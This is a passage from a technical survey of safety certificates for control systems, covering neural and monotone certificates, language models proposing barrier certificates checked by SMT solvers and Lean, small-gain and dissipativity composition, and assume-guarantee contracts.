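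The program divides the state space into boxes. In a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, no state has a smaller B than a, and no state can move higher than b does under the largest disturbance. So if B(a) is at or below the threshold, the program only has to check that B is also at or below the threshold at the state b moves to under that disturbance. The network that represents B has nonnegative weights, which makes B monotone. The training error measures violations only at these corners, and once it reaches zero, the certificate is proved for the whole state space. The method needs a simulator but no equations. However, it assumes that the system is monotone, which no finite number of simulator queries can confirm.

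When a plant is monotone, a single evaluation can prove that a set is invariant. In the small plant with k = 0.8, the state (0.6, 0.2) moves to (0.6, 0.16) when both disturbances are 0.05. The new state is no higher in either variable, so by monotonicity no state below (0.6, 0.2) can ever rise above it. By symmetry, the box |x₁| ≤ 0.6, |x₂| ≤ 0.2 is invariant. A similar comparison in 10,000 dimensions would also take one evaluation.

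In each of four networks of coupled oscillators with between 118 and 13,659 state variables, the method used exactly seven more queries than there were variables. Every oscillator had its own control input. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows linearly with dimension if the number of boxes does not depend on dimension. But when the boxes have to be small, the method can need many of them. A traffic model with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes with a certificate whose conditions span one tick. For 1,000 variables, the researchers instead used conditions that span 50,000 ticks.

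Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But such an embedding can discard the links between variables, as the crude reachability calculation did, and the experiments use only plants that are already monotone.

### Recent experiments

The table lists results from 2025 and 2026. The times in the first row cover only verification of networks trained beforehand. The times for the monotonicity method also include training and are averages over ten runs.

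| Method and source | Plant | State variables | Certificate | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, Vertovec and colleagues | cart-pole and five other benchmarks | 4 for the cart-pole, 2 for at least three others | tanh networks, from 64 + 64 to 128 + 256 + 128 units | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes | 6 of 6 |
| Linear bounds, rerun by Cao and colleagues | 8 benchmarks | various | neural network | limit of 40 minutes | 4 of 8 |
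| Monotonicity, Alavi and colleagues | freeway traffic | 1,000 | monotone network | 9 minutes | certified |
| Monotonicity, Alavi and colleagues | oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | monotone network | 13 minutes | certified |
| Monotonicity, Alavi and colleagues | ribosome flow | 1,000 | monotone network | 3.9 hours | certified |
| FOSSIL 2.0, rerun by Alavi and colleagues | population model | 2 | neural network | 48 seconds | certified |
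| FOSSIL 2.0, rerun by Alavi and colleagues | same model, larger versions | 3 to 100 | neural network | limit of 12 hours | none |
| FOSSIL 2.0, rerun by Cao and colleagues | 49 benchmarks | various | neural network | limit of 40 minutes | 8 of 49, 5 under exact conditions |

Linear bounds verify the same trained networks much faster than dReal does. Vertovec and colleagues verified one certificate in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, and another in 5.8 seconds, compared with 1,820. On two more, including the largest network, dReal reached its time limit. Part of the difference is because their method runs on a graphics card.

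Verifying the largest network took 9,142 regions and 145 seconds, whereas verifying one with two layers of 64 units took three million regions and 36 minutes. The plant and the shape of the certificate therefore mattered more than the number of weights. The first row shows only how well the verifier works on a network that has already been trained well. When Cao and colleagues ran training and verification together, the method succeeded on half of the plants.

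The guarantee also stops at the edge of the checked region. The cart-pole's safe set limits the cart's position, and the check covers pole angles up to 30 degrees. The published conditions do not require the certificate to exclude states at the 30-degree edge, so nothing is proved about a trajectory once it tips the pole further. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and define safety only while the trajectory remains in the region.

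FOSSIL 2.0 is a general tool, while the monotonicity method exploits a special property of the test plants, so comparing them doesn't show that general neural certificates can scale to thousands of dimensions. For large plants without this property, one alternative is to train a small certificate for each component and combine the certificates.

### Language models that propose certificates

A large language model can serve as the learner instead of a network trained for one plant. It reads the plant's equations and writes a formula for the certificate, and for the controller if the plant needs one. Formulas are often much easier to verify than networks. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 100 plants with one to eight state variables, of which 68 also needed a controller. Its program first looks up a similar solved problem and gives it to the model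 as an example. It then tests each proposal on 5,000 sampled states, sends those that pass to SMT solvers, and returns any violations to the model.

LLM2Cert uses a benchmark of 105 tasks, 80 from the literature and 25 that Cao and colleagues added or made harder, for example with more state variables or limits on the input. It covers stability as well as safety. When the SMT solvers fail, the program uses Lean, a proof assistant whose small trusted kernel checks every step of a proof. A language model writes the Lean proof and uses error messages to revise it.

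| Benchmark | Language model | Solved with one proposal | Solved with the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierBench, 100 tasks | ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 46 |
| BarrierBench, 100 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| LLM2Cert, 105 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 81 |

The success rates on the two benchmarks are not comparable, and some BarrierBench tasks are easy. In one published example, the plant's distance from the origin shrinks to a hundredth of its previous value in a single tick, so a circle around the origin is an obvious certificate. In another, the controller has a separate, unlimited input for each of the four state variables. The newer benchmark is harder in this respect. LLM2Cert solved 66 of the 80 tasks from the literature but only 15 of the 25 others.

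One task shows how the parts work together. The plant is

x₁′ = x₂ + u₁

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the inputs uᵢ = −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²) and the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. SMT solvers quickly confirmed that the inputs respect their limits, that the initial states lie inside the circle and that the disc lies outside it.

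The remaining condition was that W increases everywhere on the circle, so that no trajectory can cross it outwards. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal needs bounded variables, and cvc5 ran out of time after 30 seconds. The model's third Lean proof succeeded. On the circle, the two inputs together contribute at least 1 to the rate of change of W, the cosine term contributes at least 0 because 1 + cos x₁ is never negative, and the remaining terms contribute at least −0.7. W therefore grows at a rate of at least 0.3.

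The two kinds of checker, SMT solvers and Lean, complement each other. Of the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert found, SMT solvers alone could verify all 41 with polynomial formulas but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone verified 30 of the polynomial certificates and 34 of the others, but it averaged more than eight minutes per plant where it succeeded, while SMT took seconds. With feedback but without Lean, LLM2Cert solved only 57 of the 105 tasks, fewer than the 63 that needed just one proposal. Cao and colleagues reconstructed the figure of 63 from successful runs, apparently with both checkers available. If so, adding Lean contributed at least as much as the model's ability to correct itself.

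### Why the proposer can be untrusted

A sound checker accepts only true statements, so its guarantee does not depend on whether a certificate comes from an expert, a language model or a random number generator. The guarantee holds even though language models make mathematical errors and nobody can inspect how they arrive at a formula. A poor proposer only wastes time and leaves tasks unsolved.

The number of attempts does not matter either, though it does in testing. A candidate that violates its conditions on a thousandth of the sampled region has a 0.7 per cent chance of passing a test on 5,000 random states. Among 1,000 such candidates, about seven will pass by luck, but none of the 1,000 could be proved to satisfy the conditions.

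Whether a certificate can be trusted then depends on the checker and the statement it checks. In LLM2Cert, the model may write the body of a Lean proof but cannot change the theorem, and an audit rejects proofs that leave gaps or introduce new axioms. But LLM2Cert accepts SMT solvers' verdicts without a Lean proof for 253 of the 296 conditions behind its 81 certificates, so a solver error could lead it to accept a false certificate. BarrierBench sometimes replaces functions such as sine with Taylor approximations before calling a solver. Unless someone also bounds the approximation error, the proof applies to a slightly different plant.

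An incorrect statement is more dangerous, because a proposer that tries many candidates may find one that exploits the error. Suppose the task is to find an invariant set, described by B ≥ 0, that contains no unsafe state. The constant function B = −1 qualifies because its set is empty, so the set contains no unsafe state and no trajectory can leave it. Cao and colleagues exclude this answer by requiring a nonempty set. If the statement omits an actuator's limits, a proposer can satisfy it with an input that the actuator cannot deliver, and the checker will correctly confirm the proof.

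## Combining guarantees of components by gain and energy conditions

Checking one certificate for a whole power grid or a long convoy is usually infeasible. Compositional methods instead find a certificate for each component, then test whether the certificates are compatible, because neighbouring components disturb each other. Most of the earlier proofs for the fast unit of the small plant assumed that the slow store stays within |x₁| ≤ 1. That bound also needs a proof, which in turn requires a bound on the fast unit.

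### Local certificates with a term for the neighbours

Suppose each component i has a nonnegative function Vᵢ of its own state, such as |xᵢ|. A neighbour can push Vᵢ up at any tick, so it makes no sense to require that Vᵢ always falls. The local certificate instead has to satisfy

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ aᵢVᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + cᵢ,

where the sum runs over the neighbours. The number aᵢ is the share of the component's own deviation that survives one tick, gᵢⱼ limits how strongly neighbour j can push, and cᵢ covers the disturbance. None of these numbers is negative.

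For the small plant, take Vᵢ = |xᵢ| and the verified controller u₂ = −0.8x₂ from the previous section. As long as |x₂| ≤ 0.375, so that the input stays within its limit,

|x₁⁺| ≤ 0.9|x₁| + 0.05|x₂| + 0.05

|x₂⁺| ≤ 0.4|x₂| + 0.05|x₁| + 0.05.

The rest of the proof uses only these numbers, not the equations behind them, so the components may be unlike. One Vᵢ can be an energy function from a textbook, another can be a neural network that an SMT solver has checked, and a third can belong to a component with twenty state variables. The functions may also have different units. If one is in degrees and another in metres, some gains have units of degrees per metre, but the units cancel around every loop.

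The components must share a clock and agree on what they exchange. Each inequality must also hold for every neighbour state that can occur, so it is a simple form of the contracts in the next section. If a component's equations are unknown, the numbers in its inequality must come from data, which changes the guarantee.

### The small-gain condition

Write the local inequalities one below the other, with the values Vᵢ in a vector v and the numbers aᵢ and gᵢⱼ in a matrix G. Then

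v⁺ ≤ Gv + c

holds entry by entry. Leave out the disturbance for the moment. Since G has no negative entries, applying it again preserves the inequality, so after k ticks v is at most Gᵏv(0). The powers Gᵏ shrink to zero exactly if the spectral radius of G, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. This is the small-gain condition.

Under this condition, the local certificates also add up to a single one. Choose the weights

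pᵀ = 1ᵀ(I + G + G² + …),

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. Multiplying by G removes the first term of the series, so pᵀG = pᵀ − 1ᵀ. The weighted sum V = Σ pᵢVᵢ therefore satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − Σ Vᵢ(xᵢ),

which makes it a Lyapunov function for the whole system. In the small plant, the spectral radius is 0.905 and V = 11.3|x₁| + 2.6|x₂|. The slow store gets the larger weight because its deviations last longer and keep pushing the fast unit.

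A falling sum does not keep every component safe, since one term can rise while the others fall. For safety with disturbances, it is easier to look for a vector s of limits with Gs + c ≤ s. If every Vᵢ starts within its limit, they all stay there. In the small plant, s = (1, 0.375) works because Gs + c = (0.97, 0.25). This proves that |x₁| ≤ 1 for all starts in this box. Such limits exist for every c if the spectral radius of G is below one, but they may allow states outside the safe set.

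Two special cases are useful. If every row of G adds up to less than one, the condition holds, and each component can check its own row. With two components and a₁, a₂ < 1, the condition becomes

g₁₂/(1 − a₁) · g₂₁/(1 − a₂) < 1.

Each factor is a long-run gain, which bounds how far a component eventually moves if its neighbour's deviation stays at one. In the small plant, the gains are 0.5 and 0.083, and their product is only 0.04.

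### The dissipativity condition

A gain measures the strength of a neighbour's push and ignores its direction. Dissipativity keeps the direction. Each component receives a signal wᵢ from its neighbours and returns an output yᵢ. Its function Vᵢ now plays the part of stored energy and must satisfy

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) − Vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ sᵢ(wᵢ, yᵢ).

The supply rate sᵢ limits how much the surroundings can add in one tick. It is usually quadratic, with a symmetric matrix Xᵢ, so that sᵢ = [wᵢ; yᵢ]ᵀXᵢ[wᵢ; yᵢ]. The network's topology is a matrix M that specifies who receives what, w = My. Give the components positive weights pᵢ and add up their inequalities. The total Σ pᵢVᵢ then changes by at most

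yᵀ [M; I]ᵀ X(p) [M; I] y,

where X(p) contains the blocks pᵢXᵢ, arranged to match the order of w and y. If the matrix between yᵀ and y has no positive eigenvalue, the total never rises. If all its eigenvalues are negative, the total falls whenever some output differs from zero. For given supply rates, finding the weights is again a semidefinite program.

In continuous time the supply rate can be literal power, the product wᵢyᵢ of, say, a voltage and a current. If two such components are connected so that w₁ = −y₂ and w₂ = y₁, their supply rates −y₁y₂ and y₁y₂ cancel. One component receives exactly the power that the other gives up, so the total energy cannot rise however strongly the two interact. The generator and the battery mentioned earlier can meet this condition despite having different numbers of state variables.

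The small-gain condition for two components is the special case sᵢ = γᵢ²wᵢ² − yᵢ², which has no product of wᵢ and yᵢ. With weights 1 and p, the matrix inequality reduces to γ₁² < p and pγ₂² < 1. A suitable p exists if and only if γ₁γ₂ < 1.

### Two loops with the same gains

Suppose local control leaves two components with

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂

x₂⁺ = 0.3x₂ − 0.9x₁.

The two components have long-run gains of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. The product is 1.54, which is above 1, so the small-gain test fails. The system is still stable because both eigenvalues have modulus 0.83.

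Dissipativity finds a proof. With V₁ = x₁² and V₂ = x₂², the changes in one tick are

s₁ = −0.75x₁² + 0.6x₁x₂ + 0.36x₂²

s₂ = 0.81x₁² − 0.54x₁x₂ − 0.91x₂².

The middle terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. With weights 1 and 0.6, the function x₁² + 0.6x₂² changes by

−0.264x₁² + 0.276x₁x₂ − 0.186x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at zero, because 0.276² is less than 4 × 0.264 × 0.186. The function falls by at least 10 per cent per tick.

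Changing −0.9 to +0.9 leaves the gains the same, but one eigenvalue is then 1.14, and deviations grow by 14 per cent per tick. In the first loop, a rise in x₁ lowers x₂, which brings x₁ back down, whereas in the second each component reinforces the other. The middle terms of s₁ and s₂ then have the same sign, and no choice of weights works.

The small-gain test gives both systems the same matrix G, with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.3), which is the matrix of the unstable system. A sound test that receives only these numbers must therefore reject the stable system too, whatever the weights. Because the small-gain test discards signs, its result is always the one for the worst combination of signs.

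Because of this caution, a system that passes the small-gain test remains stable under any fixed delay in its links, and even if someone gets the sign of a coupling wrong. The proof with x₁² + 0.6x₂² depends on the sign and the timing of the coupling, so it no longer applies if either changes. For example, if the second component of the stable loop reacts to x₁ two ticks late, the correcting push arrives after x₁ has already swung back, and the deviations grow by about 1 per cent per tick. Dissipativity is therefore the better tool where physics fixes the direction of the exchange, while small gains are safer for components that communicate over an unreliable network.

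### Composing finite abstractions

Component-wise reasoning also makes grids small enough to compute. A joint grid for ten rooms has the 10¹³ cells calculated earlier, but a program can instead build a model of each room and treat the neighbouring temperatures as inputs. At 20 cells per room, a room with four neighbours needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations, and a room with one neighbour needs 20² = 400.

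In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to rooms with random temperature noise. They seek a two-way relation, in which the plant and the finite model can each match the other's moves up to a stated error. Up to that error, a failed controller search is then more informative than with the one-way relations described earlier.

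The construction first compares each noisy room with a noise-free copy, which costs an error ϑ in the average, and then replaces the copy with a finite model that has error ε. For the whole building, the error is 2ε + ϑ and does not grow with the number of rooms. In return, each component must suppress its neighbours' errors. If a component retains a share a of its own error per tick and picks up a share g of its input error, the theorem requires

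aε + g(3ε + 2μ) ≤ ε,

where μ is the permitted mismatch between the inputs of the plant and the model. The neighbours' errors count three times because they enter at several steps of the two-way comparison. So a + 3g has to be below one, while the row test above would accept a + g < 1.

This condition is hard to meet for rooms with thin inner walls. In the ten-room example, a corner room retains 0.947 of its own deviation and receives 0.05 of its neighbour's. The plain row sum is 0.997, just under one because heat is lost to the outside, but a + 3g is 1.10. The general gains the paper lists for its rooms, 0.947 and 0.976, miss the requirement by more. The ten-room guarantee therefore needs an argument beyond this theorem.

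The specification keeps the mean temperature of every room between 18 and 21.8 °C, and Saharsh and colleagues state that this does not bound the probability of safety. A room that is at 17 °C in half the runs and at 22 °C in the other half has an acceptable mean. The controller has two heaters but no cooling. A worst-case guarantee is impossible with these numbers because the noise can add 0.12 °C to every room at every tick, while a building at 21.8 °C loses less than 0.04 °C per room to the outside.

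A second test used rings of 6 to 14 rooms. Beyond a small number of rooms, building the abstraction component by component was much faster than building it jointly, and the joint method did not finish with more than ten rooms. This speeds up only the construction of the model. A game on the combined model can still involve every combination of cells unless the specification splits by room. The rooms differ only mildly. All follow the same thermal law, but they have different numbers of neighbours and slightly different heat losses, and two of the ten have a heater.

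### Small gains near the boundary of the safe set

Two robots on opposite sides of a warehouse hardly need to consider each other, and many controllers react only when something comes close. Requiring a gain condition to hold everywhere would be needlessly strict for such systems. In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) prove a small-gain theorem that concerns only safety violations.

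Each component has one or more safety indicators hᵢ, which are nonnegative when the component respects its margin. Input-to-state safety means that a limited disturbance can push hᵢ only a limited distance below zero, and that the effect of a bad start fades. The influence of another indicator is a function γᵢⱼ that is zero as long as hⱼ is nonnegative. If hⱼ drops to −1, then γᵢⱼ(−1) limits how far it can drag hᵢ down. The theorem requires that for every loop of indicators and every s < 0,

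γ₁₂(γ₂₃(…γᵣ₁(s)…)) > s.

This means that a violation must be smaller after travelling once around a loop. Designers then set the margins wider than the distances they need, so that the small violations that remain do no harm.

Wang and colleagues apply their method to a controller that robot builders had already tried in experiments, but they know of no earlier proof of its robustness. Each agent moves at a commanded velocity in the plane. If it comes closer to an obstacle than a set distance, the controller adds a repulsion proportional to the shortfall. Other agents repel it in the same way, but weaker by a factor λ. Agents avoiding each other could push one another into obstacles.

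The formulas in the proof show how much mutual repulsion is acceptable. For N agents, the gain between two agents' obstacle indicators can be made arbitrarily close to 2m/(1 + m), where m = (N + 1)λ. This value is below one exactly when λ < 1/(N + 1), which is the theorem's upper limit on λ. With three agents and λ = 0.2, the gain is about 0.89.

The safety proof holds for any number of agents, but its conditions become harder to meet as the number grows. Obstacles must be more than 2dₒ + 2(N + 1)dₐ apart, where N is the number of agents and dₒ and dₐ are the required distances from obstacles and between agents. With dₒ = 0.5 and dₐ = 0.1, this is 1.8 for three agents and 21.2 for a hundred. The theorem requires this spacing even when the agents are far from each other.

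The simulation has three agents and ten obstacles, with the closest obstacles 2.5 apart. For this setup, the theorem requires a repulsion constant above roughly 8.7. With a constant of 9 the agents kept their distances, and with 0.3 they came too close to obstacles. Because 0.3 is nearly thirty times smaller than the threshold, the comparison confirms that weak repulsion is dangerous but doesn't show how conservative the threshold is. The general theorem permits unlike components, but the agents here are all identical.

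### Neural certificates for networks

When each component's certificate is a neural network, the learner and verifier can work on one component and its neighbours at a time. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) does this for agents that must reach goals without colliding. In continuous time, its local condition for reaching the goal requires Vᵢ to change at a rate of at most Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ, with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour. Every eigenvalue of the matrix of λᵢⱼ values must have a negative real part, which is the continuous-time form of the small-gain condition.

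As the agents move, their neighbourhoods change. If a neighbour moves out of range, its term disappears from the bound. That term is never negative, so the bound that includes it still holds. One fixed matrix therefore covers all neighbourhoods.

For safety, each agent has a function hᵢ whose rate of change must be at least Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ, again with μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for the neighbours. This needs no eigenvalue condition. When hᵢ reaches zero and every other hⱼ is nonnegative, the sum is nonnegative too, so hᵢ cannot fall further. But inside the safe set, a positive hⱼ can only raise the rate that agent i must achieve. A neighbour's term relaxes the requirement only where its hⱼ is already negative. The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers that case directly and includes disturbances, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.

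The paper reports controllers and certificates trained for a platoon with a leader and three identical followers, and checked with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. The check uses a learned discrete-time model of the dynamics, with safety margins for discretisation and model error. The model-error margin comes from the largest error measured at the points of a grid. The error could be larger between those points, so extending the result from the model to the plant relies on measured errors rather than a proven bound. The paper also reports simulated runs for a team of four robots among three obstacles.

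In the platoon, the controller from which training started had an average time to collision of 27.4 and a velocity error of 0.38. The certified controller had an only slightly longer time to collision, 27.9, and a larger velocity error, 0.43. Certificates without neighbour terms gave worse results on both measures, 24.0 and 0.44.

Earlier neural methods divide the task differently. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) trains a Lyapunov function with neighbour terms for each component and combines these functions using a small-gain condition. Similar components can share one function. The method aims at stability, so safety would need a separate proof. *GCBF+* (2025) aims at collision avoidance among many agents. It trains a single barrier function that every agent evaluates on its own neighbourhood, so it treats the agents as identical. If the trained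 function satisfied its inequality at every state, safety would follow for a group of any size. But training checks the inequality only on samples, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the method lacks formal verification, so its safety is measured rather than proved.

### From three vehicles to three hundred

Training and verification took Zhou and colleagues about 37 minutes for three followers and two hours for six, but timed out for 30 and 300. They therefore reuse the three-follower controller and certificate for the longer platoons without further computation, and attribute the method's scalability to this reuse.

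Their theorem permits reuse when each agent of the new system can be matched to an agent of the verified one with the same dynamics and the same neighbourhood. As printed, it requires a different verified agent for each new agent. A platoon of thirty vehicles cannot be matched this way to a verified platoon of three, so the theorem covers systems no larger than the verified one, but not the longer platoons. A version that allowed several vehicles to be matched to the same verified one might be true, but its proof would also have to show that the matrix λ for the long platoon has the right eigenvalues.

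A long chain can satisfy the small-gain condition and still amplify errors from one component to the next. Suppose each vehicle in a platoon reacts only to the one in front, and its spacing error follows xᵢ⁺ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.6xᵢ₋₁. The matrix G is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, all 0.5, and the small-gain condition holds for a platoon of any length. But the long-run gain from each vehicle to the one behind it is 1.2. If the leading vehicle keeps an error of 10 centimetres, the error settles at 62 centimetres for the tenth vehicle behind it and 24 metres for the thirtieth.

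String stability rules this out by requiring an error bound that does not depend on the number of vehicles. In this example, it holds if the coupling is at most 0.5 instead of 0.6, which keeps the gain at or below one. The row test is stricter than the eigenvalue condition and fails for a coupling of 0.6, since 0.5 + 0.6 exceeds one. If every row sum is at most some fixed number below one, the same error bound holds for every vehicle in a platoon of any length.

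A designer has more freedom when the vehicles in a convoy differ, because their gains multiply. A heavy truck with a gain of 1.2 amplifies an error, but if a car with a gain of 0.8 follows it, the pair passes on only 96 per cent of the original error. The designer can therefore accept such trucks as long as they do not follow each other too often. A designer who instead proved a bound for one vehicle and applied it to the whole convoy would either reject the truck outright or, after examining only the car, miss the truck's amplification.

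Zhou and colleagues also describe a 2025 method that trains neural certificates for string stability and proves the property with verification tools. They say it neglects safety and the limited range of communication. String stability alone does not prevent a collision. If the first follower's error exceeds its gap to the leader, the follower hits the leader, however quickly the error shrinks in the vehicles behind it.

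## Contracts between components and between control layers

Gain and energy conditions describe a component by a few numbers. Many useful facts do not fit this form, for example that a charger delivers full current within a second as long as the grid voltage is normal. An assume-guarantee contract can express any such fact by pairing an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee of what the component will do when that assumption holds. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets.

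### Refinement and composition

Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of the signals over time. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. If the surroundings violate the assumption A, the component may do anything. Adding to G all behaviours outside A therefore doesn't change which components satisfy the contract, and the result is the contract's saturated form.

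*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard operations on saturated contracts. One contract refines another if its assumption set is at least as large and its guarantee set is no larger. A component that satisfies the first contract can then replace one that satisfies the second without a new proof of the whole system. In the small plant, suppose the fast unit must keep |x₂| ≤ 1 as long as |x₁| ≤ 1. A contract to keep |x₂| ≤ 0.5 as long as |x₁| ≤ 1.2 refines this one because it guarantees a tighter bound under a weaker assumption.

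The composition of several contracts is the strongest contract that a system is sure to satisfy when each component satisfies its own. Its guarantee is the intersection of the component guarantees. Its assumption covers every behaviour in which all the component assumptions hold or some component guarantee fails. The environment therefore has to meet only the assumptions that the components' guarantees do not already ensure.

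### Circular reasoning

Let S₁ be the statement that |x₁| ≤ 1 at every tick, and S₂ the same for x₂. The slow store's contract assumes S₂ and guarantees S₁, while the fast unit's contract assumes S₁ and guarantees S₂. Their composition assumes that at least one of the statements is true and guarantees both, but nothing outside the plant can ensure that this assumption holds. If both components leave their limits, neither contract is broken, because each contract's assumption is false. Inferring from these two contracts alone that both components are safe would therefore be circular.

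Induction over time removes the circle under three conditions:

- Both guarantees hold at tick 0.
- Every loop of dependencies contains a delay, so that a guarantee at tick k + 1 ultimately rests on what held up to tick k.
- The guarantees are safety properties, so any violation has a first tick.

A first violation would then need an earlier one to cause it, which is impossible. The argument fails without a delay. If two outputs copy each other within the same tick, both can equal 5, even though each stays within ±1 whenever the other does. The argument also fails for liveness properties, but for a different reason. Two drivers can both keep the rule "I will go once you have gone" without either ever moving.

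Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build the delay into the model. Their components are Moore machines, whose output depends only on the current state, so an input can't affect the output until the next tick. Each component needs a proof that a safe state and a permitted input lead to a safe state, and that the output meets the guarantee in every safe state. The wiring needs a proof that the guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.

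### The joint proof for the small plant

Suppose |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1 at some tick. For the store,

|x₁⁺| ≤ 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.

The unit uses the verified controller u₂ = −0.8x₂, clipped to ±0.3. Its worst case is |x₂| = 1, where

|x₂⁺| ≤ 1.2 + 0.05 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.

Both contracts therefore hold one tick later, so by induction the closed loop never leaves the safe set if it starts there. This proves the bound on x₁ that was assumed in the earlier certificates for the fast unit. The gain argument in the previous section proved this bound only for starts with |x₂| ≤ 0.375.

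Neither inequality has any slack. If the plant starts at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 and both disturbances stay at 0.05, it remains there forever. If the actuator delivers 0.299 instead of 0.3, x₂ rises to 1.001 at the next tick and passes 1.1 at the seventeenth.

### Contracts in continuous time

Continuous time has no next step, so the obvious way to adapt a discrete-time contract is weak satisfaction, under which the guarantee holds up to time t whenever the assumption does. According to *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024), weak satisfaction is enough for cascade composition, where influence runs only one way, but generally not for feedback composition.

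Components can each weakly satisfy their contracts while the system they form violates the guarantees. Let x₁′ = √|x₂| and x₂′ = √|x₁|, with both variables starting at zero. While one variable stays at zero, so does the other, so each component weakly satisfies a contract to stay at zero as long as its neighbour does. But x₁ = x₂ = t²/4 also solves both equations, and in this solution both variables leave zero at t = 0.

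Strong satisfaction restores the delay by requiring that, if the assumption holds up to time t, the guarantee holds until t + δ for some δ > 0 (*Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2023). *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) runs the induction over intervals of length δ. This length has to stay fixed because shrinking intervals could add up to a finite time, as the bouncing ball's flight times do.

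*Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) gives conditions under which a component strongly satisfies its contract. The safe set must be closed, and the dynamics must be locally Lipschitz, which rules out the square root at zero. The component must also remain safe under small changes to its dynamics, which a continuous-time plant with limits as tight as those above would not.

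### Finding the limits

The limits of 1 came from the safe set, but usually someone has to find suitable limits. Suppose the store has to keep |x₁| ≤ p₁ and the unit |x₂| ≤ p₂. The contracts are compatible if

p₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5p₂

(1 + p₁)/12 ≤ p₂ ≤ 1.25 − 0.25p₁.

These inequalities are linear, so a linear program can search for the best pair. With p₁ = 1, for instance, p₂ = 0.23 leaves the most slack. Both disturbances could then grow from 0.05 to 0.088, but the unit would have to start within ±0.23. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar 2024 method by Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, which uses convex optimisation to optimise contracts for linear systems. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) addresses the related task of checking existing contracts. It also defines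 a consistent contract as one that permits at least one output for every input the assumption allows, a property without which no component can satisfy the contract.

*Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition* (Kim, 2019) also adjusts the limits, using parametric contracts, which give a separate guarantee for each level of the assumption. A program starts from a bound that is already proved and passes improved bounds back and forth between the components' contracts. For initial states with |x₁| ≤ 0.5 and |x₂| ≤ 0.1, the joint proof provides |x₂| ≤ 1. The store's contract then gives |x₁| ≤ 1, and the unit's gives |x₂| ≤ 0.167. The next round tightens these to 0.583 and 0.132, and the bounds settle at 0.565 and 0.130.

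Each round reduces the remaining error to about 4 per cent of its previous size. This factor is the product of the two gains in the small-gain test. Kim derives the classical small-gain theorem as a special case of a theorem about parametric contracts. The starting bound must hold, or the negotiation is circular again.

Kim's motivation is that a contract written for the worst surroundings gives only a coarse guarantee. With a fixed assumption of |x₂| ≤ 1, the store's bound would have stayed at 1 instead of falling to 0.565. Pessimism can also rule out every useful contract, because these contracts, like the small-gain test, ignore the direction of a neighbour's push. For the stable loop that failed that test, the limits would have to satisfy p₁ ≥ 1.2p₂ and p₂ ≥ 1.29p₁, which is possible only if p₁ = p₂ = 0.

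### A planner above a tracker

Control systems also have layers, with a slow planner that sets targets and a fast controller (the tracker) that follows them. Takayama and colleagues published a contract framework for this arrangement in May 2026. Their planner uses model predictive control. Every Tₛ seconds, it samples the plant, optimises the next N steps on a simplified model, and sends the first target value (the reference) to the tracker, which runs in continuous time on the full model.

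| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | its prediction of the next sample is wrong by at most ε | the reference changes by at most r̄ per period; the sampled state approaches the goal, up to an error that depends on ε |
| Tracker | disturbances stay within their bound; the reference changes by at most r̄ per period | the state is safe at every moment; the tracked output is close to the reference by the end of each period |

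The planner limits changes in the reference to what the tracker assumes. The tracker's accuracy at the end of one period limits the planner's prediction error at the next sample. Each layer depends on the other, but the reference for a period depends only on the sample taken at the start of that period, so the proof can proceed by induction over periods.

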